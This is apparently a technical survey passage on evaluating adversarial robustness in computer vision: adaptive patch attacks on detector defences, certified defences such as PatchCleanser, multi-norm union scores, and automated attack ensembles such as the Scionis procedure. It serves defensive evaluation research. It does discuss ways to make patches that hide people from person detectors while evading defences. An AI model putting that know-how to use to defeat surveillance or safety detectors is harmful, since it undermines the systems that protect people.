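To test SpaNN against an attack built for it, Byrd Victorica and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the attack loss and SpaNN's detection score. They made five patches for each of seven weights. Increasing the weight on avoiding detection reduced the patches' ability to hide people faster than it made them harder for SpaNN to detect.

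However, SpaNN's thresholds and clustering give no ordinary gradient, and the paper does not explain how the attack obtains one. If the gradient was poor, a larger weight on the detection score would mostly have shifted the optimisation away from hiding people. The patches would then have become weaker without getting better at evading SpaNN, which is roughly what the experiment found. The test also covered only single universal patches on one set of images.

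The defence by Zhang, Chang and colleagues uses a wavelet transform to measure the contrast between neighbouring regions at several scales, then blurs every area where the contrast exceeds a threshold of 0.17. The resulting image goes to an adversarially trained detector. The blur is meant to remove high-contrast patches, while the detector is meant to resist faint ones.

They designed three attacks. One follows the gradient through the whole system, another adds a penalty on the wavelet contrast, and the third restricts the patch to pixel values between 0.415 and 0.585, so that its contrast stays below the threshold. The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN in percent.

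| Attack | Wavelet defence alone | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Patch made on the undefended detector | 83.8 | 93.2 |
| Gradient through the system | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Penalty on contrast | 71.9 | 88.0 |
| Restricted pixel values | 58.8 | 92.7 |

Used alone, the wavelet defence loses 25 points to the attack that exploits its threshold. Adding adversarial training prevents this, and the strongest of the three attacks then lowers the AP only to 88.0%. Other attacks were more effective against the combined system, with a patch on a T-shirt reducing the AP to 62.0% and a camouflage pattern covering all the clothes reducing it to 54.6%.

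The theoretical argument for the combination has a gap. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the wavelet contrast of the change at level i is at most 2^i · ε. They conclude that a low-contrast change must be small in every pixel, which is the converse and doesn't follow. A plain white patch on a black shirt changes every pixel it covers by 1 but has no contrast in its interior. The defence also converts the image to greyscale first, so a pattern of different colours with equal brightness would show no contrast. The proof doesn't rule out such patches, though they may not fool the detector. The penalty attack could find some of them, but the team ran it with only one weight.

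### Robust, or merely hard to attack?

DIFFender seems to resist some attacks because they can't find harmful patches, rather than because few such patches exist. In the detector benchmark, its randomness hindered attacks that tried to optimise a patch through it. But in the test on a classifier, IAP succeeded on 99.8% of the images, and ordinary faint patches on 95.7%, without optimising through DIFFender. Detection and classification are different tasks, but many harmful patches can clearly get through DIFFender.

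PAD is harder to judge because it takes about 30 seconds per image. At that speed, one pass over the 614 training images in INRIA Person, a standard set of photographs of people, takes about five hours. The adversarial clothes needed 100 passes over their training images, and 100 passes here would take about three weeks, not counting the time to compute gradients. PAD's good result may therefore be due as much to the time needed to attack it as to its design. An evaluator could train a fast network to imitate PAD's masks, attack that network and test the resulting patches on PAD itself.

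The argument for Jedi is better in principle, because changing a patch to evade Jedi should weaken the patch. But IAP got past Jedi on 78.6% of the images, so a patch covering 14% of an image can evidently avoid or survive Jedi's repairs and still work. Of the defences discussed here, the combination of wavelets and adversarial training has the strongest evidence. It is deterministic, its designers could compute gradients through it, and each half covers a known weakness of the other. Its designers tested it with three attacks, but an attack by an outside group would be a better test.

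Some checks help separate the two explanations. If accuracy keeps falling with more iterations or with averaging over more random runs, the attack has not converged. If a patch that covers almost the whole object still fails, the attack is probably too weak, since little of the object is left to recognise.

### Certificates: a check from the other side

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change its prediction on a given image. The share of test images with a correct and certified prediction is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack ensemble gives an upper bound. Chiang and colleagues proposed the first certified defence against patches in the same paper in which they broke watermarking and LGS.

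PatchCleanser (2021) shows how a certificate can work for an ordinary classifier. It uses a set of masks chosen so that, wherever a patch up to a given size is placed, at least one mask covers it completely.

1. It classifies the image once under each mask. If all the predictions agree, it returns that class.
2. If they disagree, it takes each masked image whose prediction differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second cover. If all these predictions match the dissenting class, it returns that class.
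3. If no dissenting class passes this test, it returns the majority class.

An image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Any prediction made while a mask covers the patch is then correct, because the mask hides the attacker's pixels.

If all the predictions in step 1 agree, they are correct, because one of the masks covered the patch. If they disagree, step 2 can't select a wrong class, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct prediction. If the correct class is in the minority, step 2 selects it, because the image whose first mask covers the patch is classified correctly under every second mask.

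The proof doesn't depend on the patch's colours or how the attacker found them, so neither a faint patch such as IAP's nor perfect gradients help the attacker if a mask can cover the patch. The drawbacks are computation and a narrow threat model. With 36 masks, checking one image means testing 666 different pairs. A mask that hides a small sticker can't hide a shirt and trousers or 20 pixels scattered across the image, so the proof doesn't extend to general L0 attacks.

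Certified defences for object detectors use similar ideas. According to Byrd Victorica and colleagues, ObjectSeeker splits the image along horizontal and vertical lines and covers one side at a time. With 30 lines in each direction, the detector must process 120 masked images.

Zheng and colleagues compared two certified defences, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, with the uncertified ones under a fixed attack. With one patch on the detector YOLOv3, the certified defences reached an AP of 69.2% and 68.5%, while NutNet reached 87.4% and PAD 86.6%. This comparison favours the uncertified defences. For all four, AP under a fixed attack is only an upper bound on worst-case AP, but no attack can push a certified defence below its certified level. An attack designed for NutNet is known to lower its AP.

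Certificates can also be used to check the attack suite. If the robust accuracy measured with an ensemble is below the certified figure, either the code has a bug or the attack has left the certified threat model. If it is far above the certified figure, the attack may be weak or the proof may be loose. When the two figures are close, as they were for Croce and Hein's digit classifier, both are close to the true robust accuracy.

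## How is robustness to several norms measured at once?

Each test so far fixes one threat model, such as 20 changed pixels, one patch or an L1 size of 12. Under a union threat model, the attacker may pick whichever norm works best on each image, so the evaluator must combine the results of several ensembles into one figure.

### Union, average and worst-norm scores

Union robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack in every norm. AutoAttack applies the same rule to its four attacks, and a union test extends it across norms.

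Two other scores use only the robust accuracy for each norm. The average is the mean of these accuracies, and the worst-norm score is the lowest. Neither depends on whether attacks in different norms succeed on the same images.

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and the evaluator attacks each of them in three norms:

| Attack | Images broken | Images left standing | Robust accuracy |
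|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 60% |
| L2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 60% |
| L1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 10 | 60% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 8 | 9, 10 | 20% |

The average and worst-norm scores are both 60%, but the union score is 20%. If the attacks in all three norms had broken only images 1 to 4, all three scores would be 60%. The union score cannot exceed the worst-norm score, which cannot exceed the average.

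The average score measures robustness to an attacker who picks a norm at random, the worst-norm score to one who must use the same norm on every image, and the union score to one who can choose any norm for each image. Tramèr and Boneh consider the union score the more natural measure for security.

To measure robustness to several norms at once, an evaluator runs each norm's attack ensemble on the same images, using L1-AutoAttack for L1, and records the result for every image. Later ensembles can skip images that an earlier one has already made the model misclassify, but then the evaluator gets no separate figures for the later norms. Scionis and colleagues needed those figures because they ranked 30 models on each norm.

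### Why no single ball is enough

At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, none of the L-infinity, L2 and L1 balls contains the other two, so testing one is not enough. Changing all 3,072 entries by the L-infinity limit of 8/255 gives an L1 size about eight times the limit of 12. Changing one entry by 1 gives a size of 1 in all three norms, which is within the L1 limit but about 32 times the L-infinity limit and twice the L2 limit.

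The L2 ball also contains changes that lie outside both the L1 and L-infinity balls. Suppose an attacker changes one entry by slightly more than 8/255 and each of the other 3,071 by 0.0039. The first entry exceeds the L-infinity limit and the total exceeds the L1 limit, but the L2 size is about 0.22. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2022) gives a formula for the smallest L2 size at which a change can exceed both limits, which is about 0.22 for these radii.

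### The trade-off between norms

A model may also have to give up some robustness in one norm to gain it in another. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for an artificial task in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label most of the time, say 95%. Each weak feature is random noise shifted slightly towards the label.

With 10,000 weak features, noise of standard deviation 1 and a shift of 0.03, the sum of the weak features averages 300 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore matches the label 99.9% of the time.

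Suppose an L-infinity attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, and an L1 attacker can make changes that total up to 2 across all features. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into a negative number. The L1 attacker can apply the full change of 2 to that feature and flip its sign, which reduces accuracy to zero.

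A classifier that uses the sum of the weak features has the opposite problem. The L1 attacker can move the sum by only 2, but the L-infinity attacker can move it by 600, from an average of 300 to −300. According to the theorem, every classifier, including any compromise between these two, is wrong at least half the time when averaged over the two attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh point out that this task is much simpler than classifying real images, so the theorem does not prove that the trade-off is inevitable in practice. They found a smaller trade-off on CIFAR-10, using radii of 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255, about 7.8, for L1. One specialised model reached 71.0% robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks, and another reached 66.2% under L1 attacks. A single model that matched both specialists could have a union score of up to 66.2%, but their best model reached 61.1%.

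That model's average was 64.1%, three points above its union score. With two norms, this difference is half the share of images that exactly one attack breaks, so only about 6% of the images withstood one attack but not the other.

On MNIST, gradient masking made the results worse. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0, and the networks learned to ignore any value below the L-infinity limit. An L1 or L2 attack can push a pixel past this threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses it. One model trained on all three norms appeared to resist L1 and L2 attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% when Tramèr and Boneh used gradient-free attacks. A union test therefore needs strong attacks in every norm, including some that do not use gradients.

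### Attacks that mix two norms

A union score covers an attacker who chooses between norms, but not one who combines them. Tramèr and Boneh also studied the second kind, who uses part of the budget in each norm. For example, the attacker could change every entry by up to 4/255 and then change a few entries further, by a total of up to 6 in L1 norm. Each change stays within half the usual radius for its norm, but their sum can lie outside both balls.

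Mixing L-infinity and L1 attacks does not help against a linear classifier. If the full L-infinity attack lowers the margin by 3 and the full L1 attack lowers it by 2, half of each lowers it by 2.5. A mixture's effect is always a weighted average of the two, so it can't be larger than the stronger attack's.

Neural networks are not linear, so Tramèr and Boneh tested mixed attacks on models trained for the union. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 images.

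| Dataset and attacks | Attacker chooses one | Attacker may mix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and small rotations or shifts | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| MNIST, L-infinity and small rotations or shifts | 83.8 | 62.6 |

They interpreted the first row as agreeing with the linear prediction, but at least 31 images withstood both separate attacks and fell to the mixed one. Some of these may have fallen only because the mixed attack was another attempt, so the result doesn't show how much the mixing itself contributed. The effect of adding rotations is large enough to leave little doubt.

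In one version of Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, a nonlinear classifier can resist the union, but no classifier can resist the mixtures. A high union score therefore does not guarantee robustness to mixed attacks.

### The convex-hull argument

The mixtures of an L-infinity and an L1 change form the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein use this set to argue that a model trained on L1 and L-infinity attacks does not also need training on L2 attacks.

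For a linear classifier with weights w_i and margin m, the argument takes only a few steps. Ignoring the pixel range, each attacker can lower the margin by at most:

- ε∞ · Σ|w_i| under L-infinity
- ε₁ · max|w_i| under L1
- ε₂ · √(Σ w_i²) under L2

If the L∞ and L1 attacks both fail, then Σ|w_i| < m/ε∞ and max|w_i| < m/ε₁. Since Σ w_i² ≤ max|w_i| · Σ|w_i|, it follows that √(Σ w_i²) < m/√(ε₁ε∞). An L2 attack with radius at most √(ε₁ε∞) must therefore fail too.

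For radii of 12 and 8/255, this gives about 0.61, above the usual L2 limit of 0.5. Croce and Hein's exact formula gives almost the same value, although they print it as 0.6178. An L2 ball of this radius fits inside the convex hull, but the largest that fits inside the union has a radius of 0.22. The argument therefore depends on the classifier resisting everything in the hull, including the mixtures.

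A linear classifier that resists all perturbations in both balls also resists those in the space between them, because its decision boundary is flat. A network's boundary can bend into that space. Croce and Hein expect the result to hold approximately for piecewise-linear networks, but they do not prove it. The proof for linear classifiers also requires resistance to the whole L1 ball. At a radius of 12, the ball's corners lie outside the range of valid images, so resisting every valid L1 change is not enough to guarantee this.

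Croce and Hein used this argument to design a training method called E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training). For each batch of images, it runs either an L1 or an L-infinity attack, more often the one with the higher recent error. If the model fails on 60% of images under L-infinity and 40% under L1, it uses L-infinity for 60% of the batches.

On CIFAR-10, an E-AT model had 66.4% robust accuracy under L2 attacks, compared with 68.7% for a model trained on L2. Croce and Hein also varied the two training radii while keeping their product constant. The radius of the largest L2 ball inside the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, but the models' L2 robustness hardly changed. This supports the idea that the convex hull matters more than the union.

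The prediction is less favourable on MNIST, where the formula gives a radius of about 1.7 from radii of 0.3 and 10, below the radius of 2 used in the L2 test. E-AT reached 56.4% under L2, compared with 65.7% for a method that also trains on L2 attacks. The argument can save computation in training, but an evaluator still has to run the L2 attacks to find out how well it holds for a particular network.

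### How much the union scores depend on the attacks

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which searches all three balls in a single attack during training. At each step, it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient at the current perturbation.
2. It takes three candidate steps, one suited to each norm, and projects each result into that norm's ball.
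3. It keeps the candidate with the highest loss and continues from there.

MSD can switch norms during the search, but its final perturbation always lies in one of the norm balls. Two older methods from Tramèr and Boneh, MAX and AVG, run a separate attack for each norm. MAX trains on the perturbation with the highest loss, and AVG trains on all of them.

Maini and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 images with several attacks per norm and, for most attacks, ten restarts. Their L1 suite contained a gradient attack and two L0 attacks. Croce and Hein later retested some of these models, using APGD for every norm on CIFAR-10 and full AutoAttack on MNIST. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, with the original figure before the arrow and the retest figure after it.

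| Model | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 48.0 → 43.1 | 64.3 → 64.5 | 53.0 → 46.5 | 47.0 → 41.4 |
| MNIST, MSD | 62.7 → 63.7 | 67.9 → 66.6 | 65.0 → 51.0 | 58.4 → 48.7 |
| MNIST, MAX | 51.0 → 39.4 | 61.9 → 59.9 | 52.6 → 25.6 | 42.1 → 20.3 |
| MNIST, AVG | 65.2 → 58.6 | 60.1 → 60.8 | 39.2 → 22.5 | 34.9 → 21.1 |

The largest drops are under L1, where the original attacks were weakest. On MNIST, MAX led AVG by seven points in the original union scores, but the two were almost equal in the retest. The weak L1 attacks had therefore distorted both the scores and the ranking.

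Croce and Hein attribute the drop on CIFAR-10 to their stronger attacks. Part of it is probably due to the larger L-infinity radius in the retest, which was 8/255 (about 0.0314) instead of the 0.03 used by Maini and colleagues. The MNIST radii were the same in both tests.

### Does the choice of score change the ranking?

Croce and Hein also trained the same network from scratch with each method, which allows a direct comparison of the three scores. SAT, another of these methods, picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. The figures are robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs, and the last column gives the training time.

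| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 38.0 | 6.3 | 151 |
| L2 only | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 40.5 | 20.9 | 153 |
| L1 only | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 48.8 | 22.1 | 195 |
| AVG | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 | 479 |
| MAX | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 43.9 | 306 |
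| SAT | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 161 |
| E-AT | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 42.4 | 160 |

SAT and E-AT have the highest average scores, with MAX and MSD slightly behind, but MAX and MSD have the highest union scores. Averaging is also misleading for the L1-trained model, which scores 48.8% on average but only 22.1% when the attacker can choose the norm.

The worst-norm score, by contrast, is within two points of the union score on every model except the L2-trained one. On that model, L-infinity and L1 attacks are about equally strong, and each breaks some images the other misses, so the union score is 4.4 points below the worst-norm score. Even there, the failures overlap heavily. If they were independent, the union score would be about 8% instead of 20.9%.

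These results therefore differ greatly from the ten-image example. The worst-norm score approximated the union score well for models trained on several norms, but it may not do so for a new defence. An evaluator who has run all the attacks can compute the union score without running any more.

A union score also depends little on robustness to the easier norms. All the multi-norm models have L2 robust accuracy of at least 65.9%, and a moderate drop would barely affect the union score because L-infinity attacks already break most of the vulnerable images. On ImageNet, with radii of 4/255, 2 and 255, L1 was the hardest norm instead. Scores at different radii are not comparable, which is one reason Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1% looks so much better than the figures in this table.

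E-AT's main advantage is that it needs little compute, which makes it practical for large networks. Croce and Hein started with an L-infinity-trained network that had 65.6% robust accuracy under L-infinity and 8.1% under L1. Three more epochs of training with E-AT raised its union score from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowered its L-infinity robust accuracy to 54.3%. On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT raised a transformer's union score from 2.7% to 26.7%. *RAMP* (2024) also aims for robustness to several norms.

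### MultiRobustBench

Testing at one radius per norm does not show how a model behaves at other radii. To address this, *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in total. The types include norm-bounded changes, spatial transformations and colour changes. Its leaderboard started with 16 defended models and reports performance across attack types and strengths.

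Average robustness had improved, but under the worst-case attack every model was less accurate than random guessing, which changes to the image cannot affect.

A worst-case score over many attack strengths depends on the strongest attacks in the list. An attack that may change an image enough can remove the evidence for the correct class, and then even a perfect classifier will fail. The score is therefore only meaningful if the largest changes still leave the object recognisable. The average score also depends on the list, because adding more weak attacks would raise it without any change to the models.

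### The Auto-ART test

A multi-norm result can depend heavily on whether robustness is averaged over the norms or measured on the worst one. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presented a testing toolkit and applied it to ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's L-infinity leaderboard. Compared with robust accuracy under L-infinity alone, accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 percentage points lower on average, and accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points lower. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points in the paper's own results.

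The worst-norm figure is the lowest of the single-norm results, so it is not a union score. Talluri lists three L-infinity attacks, two L2 attacks and only one L1 attack, EAD. In Croce and Hein's earlier tests, EAD overestimated the robust accuracy of one L-infinity-trained model by almost 18 points. Talluri's L1 radii range from 1 to 10, all below the usual 12. Talluri does not state which radii produced the 23.5-point drop or how many images the multi-norm test used.

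The true drop at the usual radii is probably much larger. The ten models average 63.6% under L-infinity, so a drop of 23.5 points leaves about 40% in the worst norm. Croce and Hein tested five L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models at an L1 radius of 12 and found robust accuracies between 5.0% and 10.8%, 46 to 58 points below the L-infinity figures. One of those five appears to be among Talluri's ten. His result supports the claim that robustness falls in the worst norm, but his estimate of how far it falls is unreliable.

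The toolkit also reports a competitiveness ratio, defined as the average robust accuracy across norms divided by the highest. A model with 70%, 60% and 50% in three norms scores 0.86, while a model with 20% in every norm scores 1, the maximum. The ratio measures how even a model's robustness is across norms, so it can't replace the accuracies.

### What the usual union leaves out

The usual union of L-infinity, L2 and L1 covers only a small part of the L0 threat model. Maini and colleagues tested L1 instead of L0 because an L1 attacker is strictly stronger than an L0 attacker with the same radius. This is true when L0 counts features, because a change to 12 entries has an L1 size of at most 12 and therefore lies within the L1 ball of radius 12.

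But 12 entries are only four full-colour pixels, and the L0 tests described earlier allow changes to 20 or more pixels. Turning 20 black pixels white therefore takes the image far outside both the L1 ball and the convex hull. A 5 × 5 patch can do the same, since it can change 75 entries by up to 1 each.

Croce and Hein tested a larger network, trained in different ways, against such changes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Sparse-RS could change 18 pixels with 10,000 queries. Gradient attacks with ten restarts of 100 iterations optimised a 5 × 5 patch in any position and a frame one pixel wide. Five other attacks added fog, snow, textured noise, elastic distortion and JPEG-style changes. The last column gives the union over these eight attacks, and all values are percentages.

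| Training | 18 pixels | Patch | Frame | Union of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 7.3 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 2.0 |
| L2 only | 13.2 | 25.0 | 17.7 | 4.5 |
| L1 only | 40.9 | 41.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| MAX | 35.1 | 34.6 | 32.7 | 15.3 |
| MSD | 36.9 | 35.0 | 31.8 | 12.9 |
| E-AT | 39.5 | 37.7 | 30.5 | 15.9 |

For networks of this type, E-AT's union score over L-infinity, L2 and L1 is about 46%. Adding the frame attack alone would lower it to at most 30.5%, and adding all eight attacks to at most 15.9%. The L1-trained model does best against scattered pixels and patches but worse than the L-infinity-trained model against frames, so the ranking of defences differs even among sparse threat models.

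Training on several norms helps against attacks the model has not seen. MAX and E-AT score almost twice as high as the best single-norm model on the union of eight attacks. They also beat the 8.0% score of a model trained on a measure of perceived image similarity.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, formally define an unforeseen attacker as one whose allowed changes include everything the model trained against and more. Robustness to such an attacker can only be equal or lower, and they prove a bound on how much it can drop. The bound depends on how far the model's internal features can move under the larger set of changes. An evaluator who doesn't know that set can't calculate the bound directly, and so still needs to test more kinds of attack.

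The sparse figures in the table are probably also too high, because Sparse-RS alone and patch attacks of only 100 iterations both missed many vulnerable images in the tests described earlier. A union that includes L0 and patches therefore needs a full ensemble for each, as the L1 column did on MNIST. If evaluators publish the result for every image and attack, others can later add a stronger attack and recompute the union without repeating the whole test.

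## Can one procedure build an ensemble for every norm?

Researchers designed each ensemble described so far by hand for one kind of perturbation. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed a single procedure for building ensembles for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. For each norm, it chooses which attacks to run from a pool of minimum-norm attacks, and how long to run them. It compares the options using a score called the Attack Optimality Index.

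### The robustness curve and the attack frontier

The robustness curve ρ(ε) is the share of images for which a minimum-norm attack finds a distance greater than ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls as ε grows.

An evaluator combines several attacks by taking the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. Scionis and colleagues use the term "attack frontier" for the distances found when every attack in the pool runs at full length. No subset of the pool can find smaller distances, but the frontier is only an upper bound on the model's true robustness.

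The Attack Optimality Index measures how close an attack comes to this frontier:

AOI = (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the frontier's curve)

Here ε_min is the perturbation size at which the frontier's curve reaches zero, and both areas cover sizes only up to ε_min. An attack that never succeeds within this range has a flat curve with an area of ρ(0) · ε_min, so its index is 0. An attack that matches the frontier on every image has an index of 1.

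Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the pool contains two L0 attacks. The table gives the number of entries each attack had to change.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The frontier's curve reaches zero at 8 changes, so the flat curve has an area of 8. A's curve is at 100% up to 2 changes, 75% up to 4 and 50% up to 8, so its area is 2 + 1.5 + 2 = 5.5. The area is 6 for B and 5 for the frontier. A's index is (8 − 5.5) / (8 − 5) = 0.83, and B's is (8 − 6) / (8 − 5) = 0.67. A and B together have an index of 1 because they make up the whole pool.

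The index also depends heavily on the hardest image. If image 4 needed 40 changes under both attacks, A's index would rise to 0.98, although A would still need two more changes than B on image 3. A few very hard images can push every attack's index towards 1, so even a gap of one percentage point may be worth attention.

### How single attacks rank

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) introduced this index in *AttackBench* to rank single attacks. They tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For fixed-budget attacks, this limit included the search for the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded.

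Under L0, σ-zero ranked first on both datasets, with an index of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, FMN came second with 85.3% and VFGA third with 80.2%. VFGA adds random noise to selected entries. PGD0 scored 66.7% and PDPGD 39.3%. The ranking did not include Sparse-PGD.

L1 had no such clear winner. PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2% to L1-APGD's 90.9%, while L1-APGD led on ImageNet with 98.0% to PDPGD's 97.3%. EAD, the only L1 attack in Talluri's toolkit, reached about 70% on CIFAR-10.

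The software used sometimes mattered more than the attack. One popular library's version of L1-APGD scored only about 26% on CIFAR-10 because, by default, it starts from five random points, which used up its passes before it could try smaller radii. On ImageNet under L2, APGD scored 36.2% with its original code and 95.9% in another library. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while the other library used DLR by default.

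### How the procedure chooses its attacks

Scionis and colleagues score whole ensembles because the attack with the highest index is not always the best one to add. In the four-image example, running A again would add nothing if it found the same distances, but adding B would raise the index from 0.83 to 1.

Their pool contains seven attacks, most of which support only some of the norms. Each attack has one ordinary run and nine runs aimed at the highest-scoring wrong classes. Most also have five runs from random starting points. A run lasts up to 1,000 queries, where each forward or backward pass counts as one. Because the team recorded the distances during each run, they could compare different ways of dividing a query budget without repeating the attacks.

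A greedy algorithm then divides the budget:

1. It starts with an empty ensemble.
2. It considers every way of giving one run more queries, in multiples of 100. For each option, it divides the rise in the average index by the number of extra queries.
3. It takes the option with the largest gain per query and repeats step 2 until it has spent the budget or no option helps.

This may not find the best division, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

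The pool also includes a new attack, minimum-norm APGD, which adjusts the radius separately for each image during a single run. It shrinks the radius after finding an adversarial example and enlarges it otherwise. The L1 version keeps L1-APGD's sparse steps and exact projection.

The table shows how the algorithm divided 12,000 queries. PDGD is a primal-dual attack related to PDPGD.

| Norm | Queries for each attack |
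|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| L1 | minimum-norm APGD 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| L2 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; minimum-norm APGD 2,900 |
| L-infinity | minimum-norm APGD 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

σ-zero dominates the L0 ensemble because it is the only attack in the pool made specifically for L0, and minimum-norm APGD has no L0 version. Under L1, minimum-norm APGD benefits from steps designed for the intersection of the L1 ball and the pixel range. PDPGD had ranked last under L0 in AttackBench's CIFAR-10 test, but Scionis and colleagues changed how it produces sparse perturbations before adding it to the pool.

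The L2 mix is broader, probably because many L2 attacks are about equally strong. The top five L2 attacks in AttackBench's CIFAR-10 test were only 2.1 points apart, compared with 59 points under L0. DDN ranked first under L2 on both datasets but received no queries, evidently because the other attacks together left little for it to find.

### The test against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues used 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images per model. They built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on the other 13. For every norm and budget, the average index differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups, so the ensembles did not depend much on the models used to build them.

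The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. For robust accuracy, the CIFAR-10 radii are the usual ones, and the ImageNet radii are 40 for L1, 3 for L2 and 4/255 for L-infinity.

| | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average index, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Average index, new ensemble | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Models on which the new ensemble's index is equal or better | 13 | 12 | 10 |
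| Models on which its robust accuracy is equal or lower | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average change in robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | −0.6 points | −1.5 points | +0.2 points |

The comparison of indexes slightly favours the new ensembles because AutoAttack's robustness curves are approximate. The team joined AutoAttack's results at ten radii with straight lines. Robustness curves usually flatten out at larger perturbation sizes, where a straight line between two points lies above the curve, so AutoAttack's index is probably a little too low.

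Robust accuracy at a fixed radius needs no such lines, but it favours AutoAttack, which searches only at that radius. The new ensembles still did at least as well as AutoAttack on every held-out model under L2. Most of the gain came from three ImageNet models, on which they lowered robust accuracy by 3.9 to 4.8 points more than AutoAttack did. On the other ten models, the gain was at most 1.5 points.

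The largest improvement under L1 was on another ImageNet result, where robust accuracy fell from 34.5% to 32.0%. L1-AutoAttack can therefore overestimate robustness by a few points, even though its main attack was built for that norm.

AutoAttack remains slightly stronger under L-infinity at its own radius. On one ImageNet model, it lowered robust accuracy to 32.2%, while the new ensemble lowered it to 33.1%, so AutoAttack must have broken at least nine images that the ensemble missed. Running both is a sensible precaution when the exact figure matters.

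The compute requirements are hard to compare. AutoAttack stops working on an image once an attack succeeds, so at one radius it used anywhere from 192 to 7,006 queries per image on the held-out models. The largest new ensemble has a budget of 12,000 queries, but it produces the whole curve. Under L2, even the 4,000-query version had an equal or better index than AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models.

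Scionis and colleagues suggest using the smaller budgets to reject weak defences early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, testing can stop, because further queries can only lower the new curve. This saves computation but doesn't prove that the established defence is better. The established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new one.

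### How the models rank in each norm

Scionis and colleagues define a Defence Optimality Index to rank models without choosing a radius. They take the largest distance that any model achieved on each image and draw a curve from these distances, which they call the defence frontier. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier.

The table gives the ranks of six of the 20 CIFAR-10 models and their robust accuracy at the usual radii under the 12,000-query ensembles. The labels C4 to C16 come from the study.

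| Model and training norm | Rank: L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Robust accuracy: L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, L-infinity | 11 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 9.5% | 70.1% | 67.9% |
| C6, L-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| C11, L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| C8, L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| C9, union of L1, L2 and L-infinity | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
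| C16, L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

C4 would score very well on an L-infinity leaderboard, but it keeps less than 10% robust accuracy under L1. C16 ranks first under L0, but its robust accuracy against the ensemble is 0% at the usual L-infinity radius. Training against large changes to a few pixels evidently gave it almost no protection from small changes to every pixel.

C11 has the highest worst-norm score at these three radii, 43.6%, although its designers trained it only for L2. C9, trained for all three norms, has 36.0%. The models differ in more than their training norms, so this result doesn't show that L2 training is better in general. Scionis and colleagues don't report union scores, which could be lower than the worst-norm scores for both models.

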